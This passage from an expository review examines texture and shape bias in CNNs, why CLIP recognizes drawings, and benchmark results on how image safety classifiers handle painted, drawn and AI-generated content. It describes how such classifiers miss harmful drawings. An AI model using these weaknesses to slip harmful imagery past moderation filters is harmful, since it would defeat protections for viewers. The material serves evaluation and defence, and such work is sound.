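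Mummadi and colleagues pointed out that stylized training, besides making texture useless, shows the network images that vary far more in appearance, and this variety could improve robustness by itself. To separate the two effects, they trained small networks on edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines that contain shape but no variety of style. They also tried several combinations, using 20 ImageNet categories. Every network in the table except the first also trained on ordinary photographs in a second stage. The last column gives average accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

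| Training images | Shape answers, of 100 | Texture answers, of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the one trained only on photographs, but it was slightly less robust. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that varied styles produce the robustness and that the increase in shape bias is a byproduct.

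They ranked the networks by the number of shape answers, but the standard formula gives a different order. By that formula, the network trained on stylized photographs has a shape bias of 34/36, or 0.94, and the edge-map network has a shape bias of 46/61, or 0.75. Their conclusion still holds. The edge-map network is far more shape-biased than the one trained on photographs (0.75 compared with 0.22) but no more robust, and the most robust network has a shape bias of only 0.63.

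Training a safety classifier on paintings may make it better at handling altered images, but that improvement would not be evidence that it had started to recognize bodies and weapons by shape.

### Why ordinary training favors texture

CNNs can learn to classify images by shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on images in which shape and texture conflict, sometimes with shape as the correct answer and sometimes with texture. In one set, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of small S's. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

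Hermann and colleagues traced much of the texture preference to random cropping, a routine step in training. Developers usually train a network on random crops to get more variety from the same photographs, and a crop can be as small as 8 percent of the original. A crop that small from the lifeguard photograph might show only part of a forearm, keeping the texture of skin but losing the body's outline. When the researchers used crops from the center instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent.

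They then altered the colors of some training images, blurred some and added noise to others. Each change raised the shape bias further. Stronger use of these alterations, combined with larger crops and longer training, brought it to 62.2 percent without any paintings. The share of images that the network classified by shape also rose, from 11.7 to 38.3 percent, so the increase in shape bias was not only an effect of the formula.

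Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent at the same time, possibly because some categories differ mainly in texture. For example, some of ImageNet's many dog breeds have similar shapes but different coats. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, found a much larger drop in accuracy when they compared a standard network with a shape-biased one whose filters cover a wider area. The shape-biased network was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches but 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds.

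A safety policy can include some categories that depend on shape and others that depend on texture. A swastika is defined by its shape, whatever its texture. A burn may have the same outline as healthy skin and differ only in color and texture. Making a classifier rely more on shape could therefore help it recognize hate symbols but make it worse at recognizing injuries.

Hermann and colleagues also found more shape information in a network's later layers than its answers reflected. Mummadi and colleagues found something similar when they adjusted only a small set of scaling values in a photograph-trained network, using stylized images. Its shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, though none of its filters changed. So a network's answer can depend on texture even when the network has detected the shape.

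### Problems with the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the design of the cue-conflict test exaggerated the difference between people and CNNs. They make three criticisms:

- The "texture" often includes more than texture. Style transfer can copy colors and pieces of outline, such as part of a clock face, along with the surface pattern.
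- The texture covers the background as well as the object. A CNN adds up evidence from the whole image, so the texture has a larger area in its favor.
- People answered by clicking on icons, and these showed the outlines of objects. Someone unsure what to choose may have picked the icon that looked most like the outline in the image.

The second problem has a large effect. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background, with no change to the networks, raised the measured shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as stylized training did.

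Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had 88 people identify either the shape or the texture in samples of these images. Agreement was fairly high on the shapes (Fleiss' kappa of 0.73) but only 0.29 on the textures. This casts some doubt on the human score of 95.9 percent, because people who can't identify a texture will naturally answer with the shape, whether or not they would prefer shape if both were equally clear.

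Kim and colleagues also object that the formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gets the shape right for 8 percent of images and the texture for 2 percent therefore has the same shape bias as one with 80 and 20 percent. The researchers showed that this can mislead in practice. When they stored the weights of trained networks with less and less numerical precision, accuracy fell but shape bias rose, apparently because the networks lost their ability to recognize textures faster than their ability to recognize shapes. When ordinary CNNs could choose from all of their categories, they named the shape in an average of only 4 percent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21 percent, so a shape bias computed from those answers would leave out three quarters of them.

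Their own test shows shape and texture in separate images, which people recognize more reliably. A network earns 1 point for ranking the correct category first, 1/2 for ranking it second and 1/100 for ranking it hundredth. ResNet-50 had almost no preference on this test, with texture making up 0.49 of its combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. However, the researchers chose objects with especially distinctive shapes or textures, and no image contains a conflict. The test measures how well a network can use each kind of information by itself, so a network with a balanced score could still follow the texture when the two disagree.

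### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of putting texture and shape in conflict. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up smaller parts, such as a wheel or an ear. They weakened texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges, and removed color by converting the photographs to grayscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names.

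The table shows what share of its original accuracy each viewer kept. A vision transformer is a network that compares all parts of an image with one another instead of sliding small filters over the image.

| Viewer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
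| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy after smoothing but only 28 percent after the finer shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, the form of parts. This also suggests that an ordinary ResNet-50 does not work quite like a BagNet. The pieces in the finer grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than BagNet's largest patches, so a network that did not use their arrangement should have lost less accuracy. The comparison is rough, because cutting up a photograph also splits features and creates false edges where the pieces meet.

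The claim in their title is stronger than this evidence supports. By their measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the fine detail, so the network may have kept its accuracy partly because it could still use texture. They also mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Such easy images probably contain enough evidence of several kinds that losing some of one kind barely lowers accuracy.

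The two experiments also test different things. A network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still recognize objects with less texture when nothing contradicts the shape. Both situations are relevant to safety classifiers. A pencil drawing of a naked person has no skin texture, which makes it similar to the images in the smoothing test. An oil painting may replace skin texture with brushstrokes, which is closer to a cue conflict.

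The features a network relies on also depend on what it has learned to classify. Burgert and colleagues found that the same kind of CNN relied more on color when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. They did not test a safety classifier. Classifiers for nudity and gore may also rely more on color, because the colors of skin and blood are informative, but this is a guess.

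### What has changed since 2018

In the table above, CLIP is the model closest to people, which is good news for the many safety classifiers that use its embeddings. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP's shape bias on cue-conflict images is about 60 percent, far above the 22 percent of an ordinary ResNet-50 but well below the human score.

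CLIP may rely on shape because it learned from captions. A caption such as "a cat on a sofa" describes the things in a picture and rarely their surfaces. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that adding language to the training of image encoders made them rely less on texture and more on shape in a small cue-conflict test. But captions can't be the only reason, because Kim and colleagues found that both CLIP-type models and DINOv2, a family of models trained on images without captions, relied more on shape than texture. Both learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so the amount and variety of data may matter too.

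*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modeled on the development of human sight also increases the use of shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model images whether or not they also learn to label them, use shape much more than traditional CNNs do, although the results varied widely between objects.

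Gavrikov and colleagues also tested a range of VLMs in their 2024 study. When asked to pick the best description of a cue-conflict image from a list, the models had shape biases between 52.9 and 73.8 percent. Most scored higher than CLIP, which many of them use as their image encoder. Compared with their own encoders, however, some VLMs were up to 7.4 percentage points more shape-biased, while others were up to 9.5 points less so. The language model must therefore affect which information determines the answer. In three VLMs they examined more closely, the language model usually put almost all its confidence in one option. In one of these three, shape and texture were the top two options for only 17.7 percent of images.

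Asking the models to identify the shape or the texture had a limited effect, even when the researchers had a language model search for more effective wording. With the best prompts, one vision-language model's shape bias ranged from 49 to 72 percent. Instructions also had a limited effect on people. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture, participants' shape bias fell only to about 70 percent.

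Those VLMs date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. They did not repeat the texture test, but one of their seven conflicts was related to it and combined the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse object 79.5 percent of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0 percent. The two Gemma 4 models chose the fine detail more often than not. Larger models were not consistently closer to people on this test.

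The result suggests that current VLMs give more weight to fine detail than people do, though coarse and fine are not the same as shape and texture, because a sharp outline is also fine detail. This bias was also hard to change by instruction. Prompts optimized to steer the models' choices made them choose the left or right half of an image almost every time, but made them choose the coarse object at most 67.5 percent of the time. The researchers found it hard to read out from the models' internal representations which object was coarse and which was fine, so the language model may have lacked the information it needed to follow the instruction. If so, adding "judge the scene as a whole, not its surface detail" to a VLM's safety policy may achieve little.

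On another test, the models agreed with people almost completely. An image can be broken into wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. The researchers combined the strengths from one image, which are a surface statistic, with the positions from another. People named the object in the image that supplied the positions 97.4 percent of the time, and every model did so at least 98.7 percent of the time. Current VLMs are therefore unlikely to recognize objects mainly by such crude statistics. The test is weaker evidence about subtler statistics, because the strengths alone may not carry enough information to identify an object.

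### Shape is not the event

A high shape bias would be desirable in a safety classifier, but it would only show that the classifier uses the shapes of objects. In the original experiment, "knife" is one of 16 categories, and a network passes if it classifies a knife with the texture of an elephant as a knife. The test doesn't cover the distinction a violence policy depends on, such as whether someone is using the knife to slice bread or to threaten a child.

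A network could likewise have a perfect shape bias and still confuse the lifeguard's rescue with the strangling. Recognizing local shapes better might help it find the man's hands, but it would still have to connect them to the right part of the woman's body and to their effect on her.

A network with a humanlike score may still make different mistakes than people do. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work by Geirhos's group in which even robust models made errors on different images than people did. A moderator who relies on such a classifier may therefore find that it misjudges pictures any person would understand. Cue-conflict tests would not reveal this problem for violent scenes, because each test image combines two objects and the only possible answers are object names.

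## Why do some models recognize drawings while others fail?

Networks trained only on photographs usually do badly on drawings. CLIP, whose embeddings many safety classifiers use, does much better. It may have learned concepts that don't depend on the medium, so that it represents a drawn knife and a photographed one the same way. Or its training images, which came from the web, may have included many drawings. A classifier built on CLIP should cope with styles nobody has used before if the first explanation is right, but may cope only with styles common in CLIP's training data if the second is.

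### What ImageNet left out

Most of the evidence comes from two test sets. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which contains 50,000 black-and-white pictures, 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The researchers searched Google Images for "sketch of" and the name of each category, took 100 results per category, and deleted irrelevant pictures by hand. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies.

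AlexNet, a 2012 CNN trained on ImageNet photographs, named 12.0 percent of the sketches correctly. Some of its mistakes suggest that it reacted to one part of a drawing. It classified a stethoscope as a hook, perhaps because of the curved tube, and an Afghan hound as a mop. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by penalizing the network during training whenever it could predict the category from a small patch alone. Accuracy rose only to 13.1 percent, and the new network made some new mistakes, such as classifying drawings of keyboards with missing keys as crossword puzzles.

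ImageNet-R covers more media, including cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. The "R" stands for renditions, meaning depictions that are not ordinary photographs. ImageNet's creators had told their annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) instead gathered 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, mostly from Flickr. Paid annotators picked out the pictures that showed the right object, and graduate students checked their selections. The researchers chose categories that are easy to tell apart, since few people could distinguish a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

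ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9 percent of ordinary photographs from these 200 categories and 63.9 percent of the renditions. Several remedies helped a little. A network with three times as many layers got 58.7 percent of the renditions wrong. Training ResNet-50 on photographs repainted by style transfer lowered its error rate to 58.5 percent, and the best combination of altered training images lowered it to 53.2 percent. Training on ten times as many labeled images made almost no difference, with an error rate of 62.8 percent.

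One network did far better when its developers first trained it on about a billion Instagram images, using hashtags as labels. Its error rate on ImageNet-R fell from 57.5 to 24.2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues did not take this as proof that the network could handle unfamiliar media, because Instagram contains a lot of art and they could not see the training images to check whether renditions were new to the network.

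### CLIP's lead

CLIP raised the same doubt a year later. During training, it learns to match each image to the correct snippet of text out of 32,768. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with the embeddings of short captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and chooses the closest. Researchers can therefore test it on ImageNet's categories without training it on ImageNet.

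In a comparison by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models classified 63.4 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. That is well below ResNet-50's 76 percent. But it also got 69.2 percent of ImageNet-R right, nearly twice ResNet-50's 36.1 percent, and 42.3 percent of ImageNet-Sketch. (ImageNet-R offers only 200 categories to choose from, which is why CLIP's score there can exceed its score on photographs.)

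OpenAI's *CLIP*, the web page that introduced the model, compares ImageNet-trained networks to a student who passes an exam by studying only past exam questions. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so its scores there should be more representative of its real ability. But the page also reports that CLIP generalizes poorly to images its training data didn't cover. It classified 88 percent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75 percent for people. Digits are much simpler than paintings, so this result already suggested that the failures came from gaps in the training data.

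### Neurons for a concept

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence for the first explanation. It examines CLIP's neurons, the units that each output a number in response to an image, and reports one that responded strongly to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of Spider-Man, and a picture of the word "spider". These images share hardly any color, texture or outline, so the neuron cannot be responding to a simple surface statistic.

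This is good evidence of what CLIP has learned, but weak evidence of how CLIP learned it. The web has countless photographs, comics and logos with "Spider-Man" in the caption. Training a network to match all of them to similar captions strongly encourages it to develop a neuron that responds to all of them. The same network might have no such neuron for something that appeared only in photographs in its training data. To test this, researchers had to train new models on different data.

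### Captions or pictures?

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's success on unusual images: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of captions in training, their use in testing, and the matching task.

They first needed a fair way to compare models, because a network that does better on photographs usually does better on drawings too. They used a measure called effective robustness:

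effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy of a typical ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet score

For example, an ImageNet-trained network that gets 68 percent of ImageNet photographs right typically gets about 14 percent of ImageNet-Sketch right. If another model also scores 68 percent on the photographs but 45 percent on the sketches, its effective robustness is 31 percentage points.

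To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues traced 463,622 ImageNet photographs back to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. They trained a CLIP-style model on the photographs and this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with category labels. Training on captions did not improve effective robustness. The CLIP-style model classified 31.5 percent of ImageNet images correctly, but only 10.9 percent of ImageNet-R and 2.7 percent of ImageNet-Sketch. Giving it the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

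They also ran the reverse test, keeping varied images but removing most of the language. CLIP-style training on nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images gave 37.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 19.9 percent on the harder test sets. The alternative model learned from the same images without captions, then trained on 1.7 million of them that a simple text search had matched to an ImageNet category. It scored almost as well, with 35.7 and 18.8 percent.

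The other proposed causes did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Changing the wording of the test captions did not make CLIP more robust, and neither did related training tasks when the images came from ImageNet. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules out dataset size. The remaining explanation was the kind of images used for training. Captions help mainly because they let developers use varied web images without paying anyone to label them. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that, across several network designs, models trained on web collections were robust, while CLIP models trained on the captioned ImageNet photographs typically lost more than half of their accuracy on the shifted test sets.

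However, training on "varied images" could help for two reasons. A huge variety of photographs might teach a network what objects look like in general, so that it can recognize drawings without having trained on any. Or the varied images might help because they include drawings.

### Removing the look-alikes

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own analysis of how much it overlaps with the test images (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore used LAION-400M, a public collection on which other researchers had trained an equally good version of CLIP. Removing duplicates within the collection left 199 million images.

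About 3.1 percent of the test images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, but only 0.04 percent had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches with close matches in LAION. It correctly classified 35 percent of sketches with no similar counterpart there, and up to 69 percent of those with a duplicate.

To find out how much these look-alikes contributed, the researchers measured the similarity between images by comparing their CLIP embeddings. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar, so that LAION had no closer matches to the test than ImageNet did. They removed 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million for ImageNet-R, then trained a CLIP model from scratch on each reduced collection.

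Removing the look-alikes lowered CLIP's accuracy from 50.2 to 44.8 percent on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9 to 69.5 percent on ImageNet-R. A typical ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14 percent on the sketches, so CLIP lost roughly 5 points of its 36-point lead over such networks.

This rules out only the simplest version of the second explanation, that CLIP did well because it had already seen the test images or very similar ones. The procedure deleted sketches of dogs that closely resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left millions of other drawings in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted that CLIP might combine what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to understand sketches of dogs. They also doubted that anyone could remove all the sketches, because it is unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug in a photograph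 should count.

### Removing every drawing

A year later, several of the same researchers nevertheless sorted the LAION images into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They relied mainly on texture. An image with fine, realistic texture counted as a photograph, even if it was a high-quality computer rendering, and one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. Collages, pages of text and photographs with large drawn elements counted as ambiguous.

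The researchers labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used some of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. They made the classifiers strict enough that about 98 percent of the images accepted as natural, and about 98 percent of those accepted as renditions, would belong in that category. This produced a set of 57 million photographs and a set of 16 million renditions. They left out the many remaining images.

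At least 7.9 percent of the LAION images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with at least 0.4 percent of ImageNet's training images (about 5,000). The reduced collection from the 2023 experiment still contained at least 6.4 percent renditions. Several test sets had more than 5 percent of images from the wrong group, so the researchers cleaned those too.

They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

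| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The middle rows are the most informative because the researchers only swapped some photographs for renditions, which more than doubled the score. The random set differs from the photographs in other ways too, including the many ambiguous images it contains. The loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there is little reason to think that more photographs would close the gap.

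Still, the model trained on photographs was right 17.8 percent of the time, while guessing would be right less than 1 percent of the time because these test sets have hundreds of categories. The sorting may have left a few drawings in the training data, but photographs probably do teach a model something that helps it recognize drawings. The researchers also found that a model that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score on renditions. It seems that a network can learn most of what it needs to recognize a drawn dog from photographs of dogs, but has to see a fair number of drawings before it can use this knowledge.

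Both explanations are partly right. CLIP has neurons that respond to a concept in several media, largely because its training data showed many concepts in several media. Removing millions of look-alikes from that data did not eliminate its success, so memorization does not explain it. But CLIP's recognition still depends on the medium in a way that a person's seems not to. The boy raised without picture books, for example, named outline drawings after seeing only a handful of pictures in his life.

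Hertzmann proposes that any system that understands real images should also understand line drawings. A CLIP model trained on 57 million photographs still fails on drawings, so either the proposal is wrong for networks or the model doesn't understand photographs in the sense he means.

### From photograph to sketch by degrees

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R divide pictures into photographs and renditions. But artists can simplify a little or a lot, and some researchers have tested networks on pictures simplified to different degrees.

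*From Photos to Sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022) compared how a CNN trained on photographs represented photographs, detailed drawings and simple sketches of the same objects at each stage of processing. In the early and middle layers, objects that were similar to one another as photographs were also similar as drawings and sketches. This match broke down in the late layers, and the network did badly at naming the drawings. Retraining only the late layers on drawings restored most of the lost performance. The earlier layers had been extracting useful information from the drawings, but the late layers couldn't use it because they had been trained only on photographs.

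*SEVA* (2023), by Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, varied the amount of detail in sketches by limiting drawing time. The benchmark contains about 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of object, some of which people had only a few seconds to draw. People and networks tried to identify what the sketches showed. Networks whose answers were closer to people's also tended to be unsure about the same sketches, but a sizable gap remained between even the best networks and people. Comparing networks with people is useful because a very hasty sketch may be unrecognizable to anyone, in which case a network that fails on it has not made a mistake that a person would have avoided.

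In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to change the style in small steps. For each object category and style, they trained a small add-on that shifts the generator's output toward that style by an adjustable amount. They left the add-on off during the first steps of generation, which fix the layout, so the object keeps roughly the same shape and position while its appearance changes. The benchmark has 192,168 images and covers eight styles, including cartoon, pencil sketch, painting and tattoo, as well as six kinds of bad weather. Automatic filters removed images that no longer showed the right object, and in a user study only about 1 percent of the remaining images failed to show it.

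Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each picture, they recorded how strongly it had to be altered before a classifier gave a wrong answer. Failures accumulated gradually as simulated snow got heavier, but most failures in the cartoon style came at about the same strength. The researchers suggest that the classifiers may have switched their answer to "comic book", which is an ImageNet category. If so, the classifiers may still have recognized the object but named the medium because it had become the most obvious thing about the picture. A safety classifier could make a similar mistake if it had learned that comics are usually harmless.

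The ranking of the classifiers changed as the painting effect got stronger. A standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other classifiers on lightly painted images but more on heavily painted ones, so the classifier that does best in a test at one strength might not do best at another.

How a network was first trained also mattered. Dünkel and colleagues compared vision transformers of the same design by dividing each one's added errors by those of AlexNet, so lower scores are better. The standard version, trained on ImageNet with labels, scored 0.93. A version trained on about ten times as many labeled images scored 0.72. One first trained on ImageNet without labels, by a method called DINO, scored 0.64. These averages include the weather images, so they don't measure the effect of style alone. But the first and last of these networks were trained on the same photographs, so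 the difference in their scores qualifies the finding that training data is nearly all that matters.

All of these pictures came from a generator, so classifiers may misclassify them because of quirks of generated images as well as their style. But the classifiers did well on generated images without added style, and training a ResNet-50 on the benchmark's images improved its accuracy on the real renditions in ImageNet-R by more than 10 percent. These results suggest that the quirks are not the whole explanation.

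### Caricatured faces

Caricatures test something different because they change the shape of a face and can leave its surface unchanged. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (Hill, Parde and colleagues, 2019) studied a network trained to recognize people in photographs. The network was shown computer-made faces based on laser scans, some exaggerated and others made more average. The network identified people more accurately as the exaggeration increased, and its embedding of a caricature was close to its embedding of the same person's undistorted face.

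Hill and colleagues' network coped with caricatures even though it had not been trained on them, probably because it had learned to tell faces apart by how they differ, and a caricature enlarges those differences. This resembles the finding that students recognized caricatures of people they knew faster than accurate drawings. But the faces shown to the network still had realistic skin and shading. A political cartoonist changes both the proportions and the medium, and the experiments with CLIP suggest that the change of medium would impair recognition more.

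### What a safety classifier inherits

If a safety classifier is built on CLIP, the embedding of a drawn knife or a painted nude probably contains much of the information the classifier needs, at least if similar subjects appear in drawings on the web. But the developers may have used only photographs to train the final part of the classifier, which turns the embedding into a classification.

A simplified example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an embedding consists of just two numbers: *v*, which is 1 for a violent scene and 0 for a peaceful one, and *d*, which is 1 for a drawing and 0 for a photograph. The final layer computes

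score = 2*v* + *w* × *d* − 1

and flags the image if the score is above 0. A photograph of a stabbing scores 1 and a photograph of a picnic scores −1, so both verdicts are right. In photographs *d* is always 0, so the training data has no bearing on what *w* should be. If *w* happens to be 0, drawings get the same verdicts as photographs. If it is −1.5, a drawing of a stabbing scores −0.5 and passes. If it is 1.5, a drawing of a picnic scores 0.5 and the classifier flags it.

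Many training methods push unneeded weights toward zero, which would be the best outcome here. But real embeddings spread content and medium over hundreds of numbers, so the weights that detect violence in photographs will also respond in some way to whether an image is a photograph or a drawing. This could happen even if CLIP recognized every drawn object perfectly.

When OpenAI fitted a simple final layer to CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet photographs, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 percent, but average accuracy on seven other test sets did not rise. If a safety classifier behaves the same way, its developers will see it improve on their photographs and may wrongly assume that it has improved on everything else. Retraining the whole network carries more risk. According to *Interpreting CLIP*, CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet were less robust than before, although still more robust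 than networks trained on ImageNet from the start.

Stable Diffusion's filter has no trained final layer, but it still needs a threshold for how close an image can be to its sensitive terms. A threshold that works for photographs may not work for drawings.

Adding drawings to the safety training can help, as the retraining by Singer and colleagues suggests, but only if harmful and harmless pictures come in the same styles. Otherwise a network can learn to rely on style, as Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stylized Meta-Album*. If a collection's landscapes are mostly impressionist and its portraits mostly realistic, a network can learn to tell them apart by the brushwork. Safety data can easily have this flaw. NudeNet, for example, may have learned from the hentai in its training images to recognize a drawing style instead of nudity. If so, it would do well on other hentai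 but could miss a nude drawn in charcoal.

These experiments also don't show how well CLIP recognizes drawings of violence or abuse. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain single objects such as dogs, strawberries and lighthouses, and the researchers who counted renditions in LAION did not count how many showed anything harmful. If the second explanation is mostly right, that number matters a great deal. Current VLMs are much more capable than the CLIP models in these experiments and can probably name a drawn knife easily. A drawing of a strangling is harder to recognize, because few artists draw one and even fewer caption it plainly.

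## Do safety classifiers still find harmful content when it is painted, drawn or generated?

Researchers have tested image networks on sketches of harmless subjects far more often than they have tested safety classifiers on paintings of violence. The most detailed evidence on safety classifiers comes from *UnsafeBench*, in which Qu and colleagues tested them on both real and AI-generated images. This overlaps only partly with a comparison of photographs and paintings, because many generated images imitate paintings or illustrations but others look like photographs, and some real images are drawings.

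### Real and generated images

The researchers took their 11 categories from the content policy of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. They turned the policy's definitions into search terms and had a language model add specific examples, such as knife attacks for violence. They used the resulting 158 terms to search LAION-5B for real images and Lexica, a gallery of pictures users made mostly with Stable Diffusion, for generated ones. They labeled the results and set aside the unclassifiable ones, which left 10,146 images. Of these, 36 percent of the 5,060 from LAION-5B and 44 percent of the 5,086 from Lexica were unsafe.

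The researchers tested eight classifiers, including NudeNet, LAION's detector (NSFW_Detector) and Stable Diffusion's built-in filter (SD_Filter). Two more, Q16 and MultiHeaded, also use CLIP embeddings. Q16 learned one embedding for "morally positive" and one for "morally negative" from about 2,900 real images, and it checks which of the two is closer to an image's embedding. MultiHeaded has five small classifiers for different harms and learned from 800 generated images. The last three are general-purpose VLMs: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The researchers asked the VLMs three differently worded questions about each image and took the majority answer.

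Seven of the eight cover sexual content. The table shows their F1 scores for that category.

| Classifier | Safety training | Real images | Generated images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | None, uses a fixed list of terms | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real images | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | Real images | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
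| InstructBLIP | General-purpose VLM | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose VLM | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose VLM | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |

Qu and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to training data. The best evidence is the contrast between NSFW_Detector and MultiHeaded. Both put a small classifier on top of CLIP, but NSFW_Detector was trained on real images and MultiHeaded on generated ones, and each did better on the kind it was trained on. CLIP's embeddings must therefore contain enough information to recognize a lot of generated sexual content, and NSFW_Detector seems to use that information poorly.

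The other rows fit this explanation less well. LLaVA improved more than MultiHeaded, although it had no safety training on generated images. NudeNet's training collection has categories for drawings and hentai, so a complete lack of drawn material can't explain the drop in its score. And SD_Filter has no safety training that could have tied it to photographs.

SD_Filter may have done worse for a different reason. It blocks any image it flags, so if it was running when users made the Lexica pictures, many of the nudes it could recognize never reached the gallery. The test would then have contained an unusually large share of the nudes it misses.

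A later benchmark also found that classifiers do best on familiar data. Li, Shi and colleagues report in *T2ISafety* that MultiHeaded had an F1 of 0.942 on the generated images from its own collection but only 0.175 on SMID, the set of real images that Q16 learned from. This gap exaggerates the effect of the medium, because MultiHeaded had an advantage on its own collection and SMID includes harms, such as inequality and deception, that the classifier was never meant to detect.

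### Different subjects under the same search terms

The other categories suggest that much of the change in scores had little to do with style. The table shows F1 for Q16 and GPT-4V in the nine categories both cover.

| Category | Q16, real | Q16, generated | GPT-4V, real | GPT-4V, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| Harassment | 0.517 | 0.416 | 0.706 | 0.635 |
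| Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| Illegal activity | 0.681 | 0.497 | 0.897 | 0.701 |
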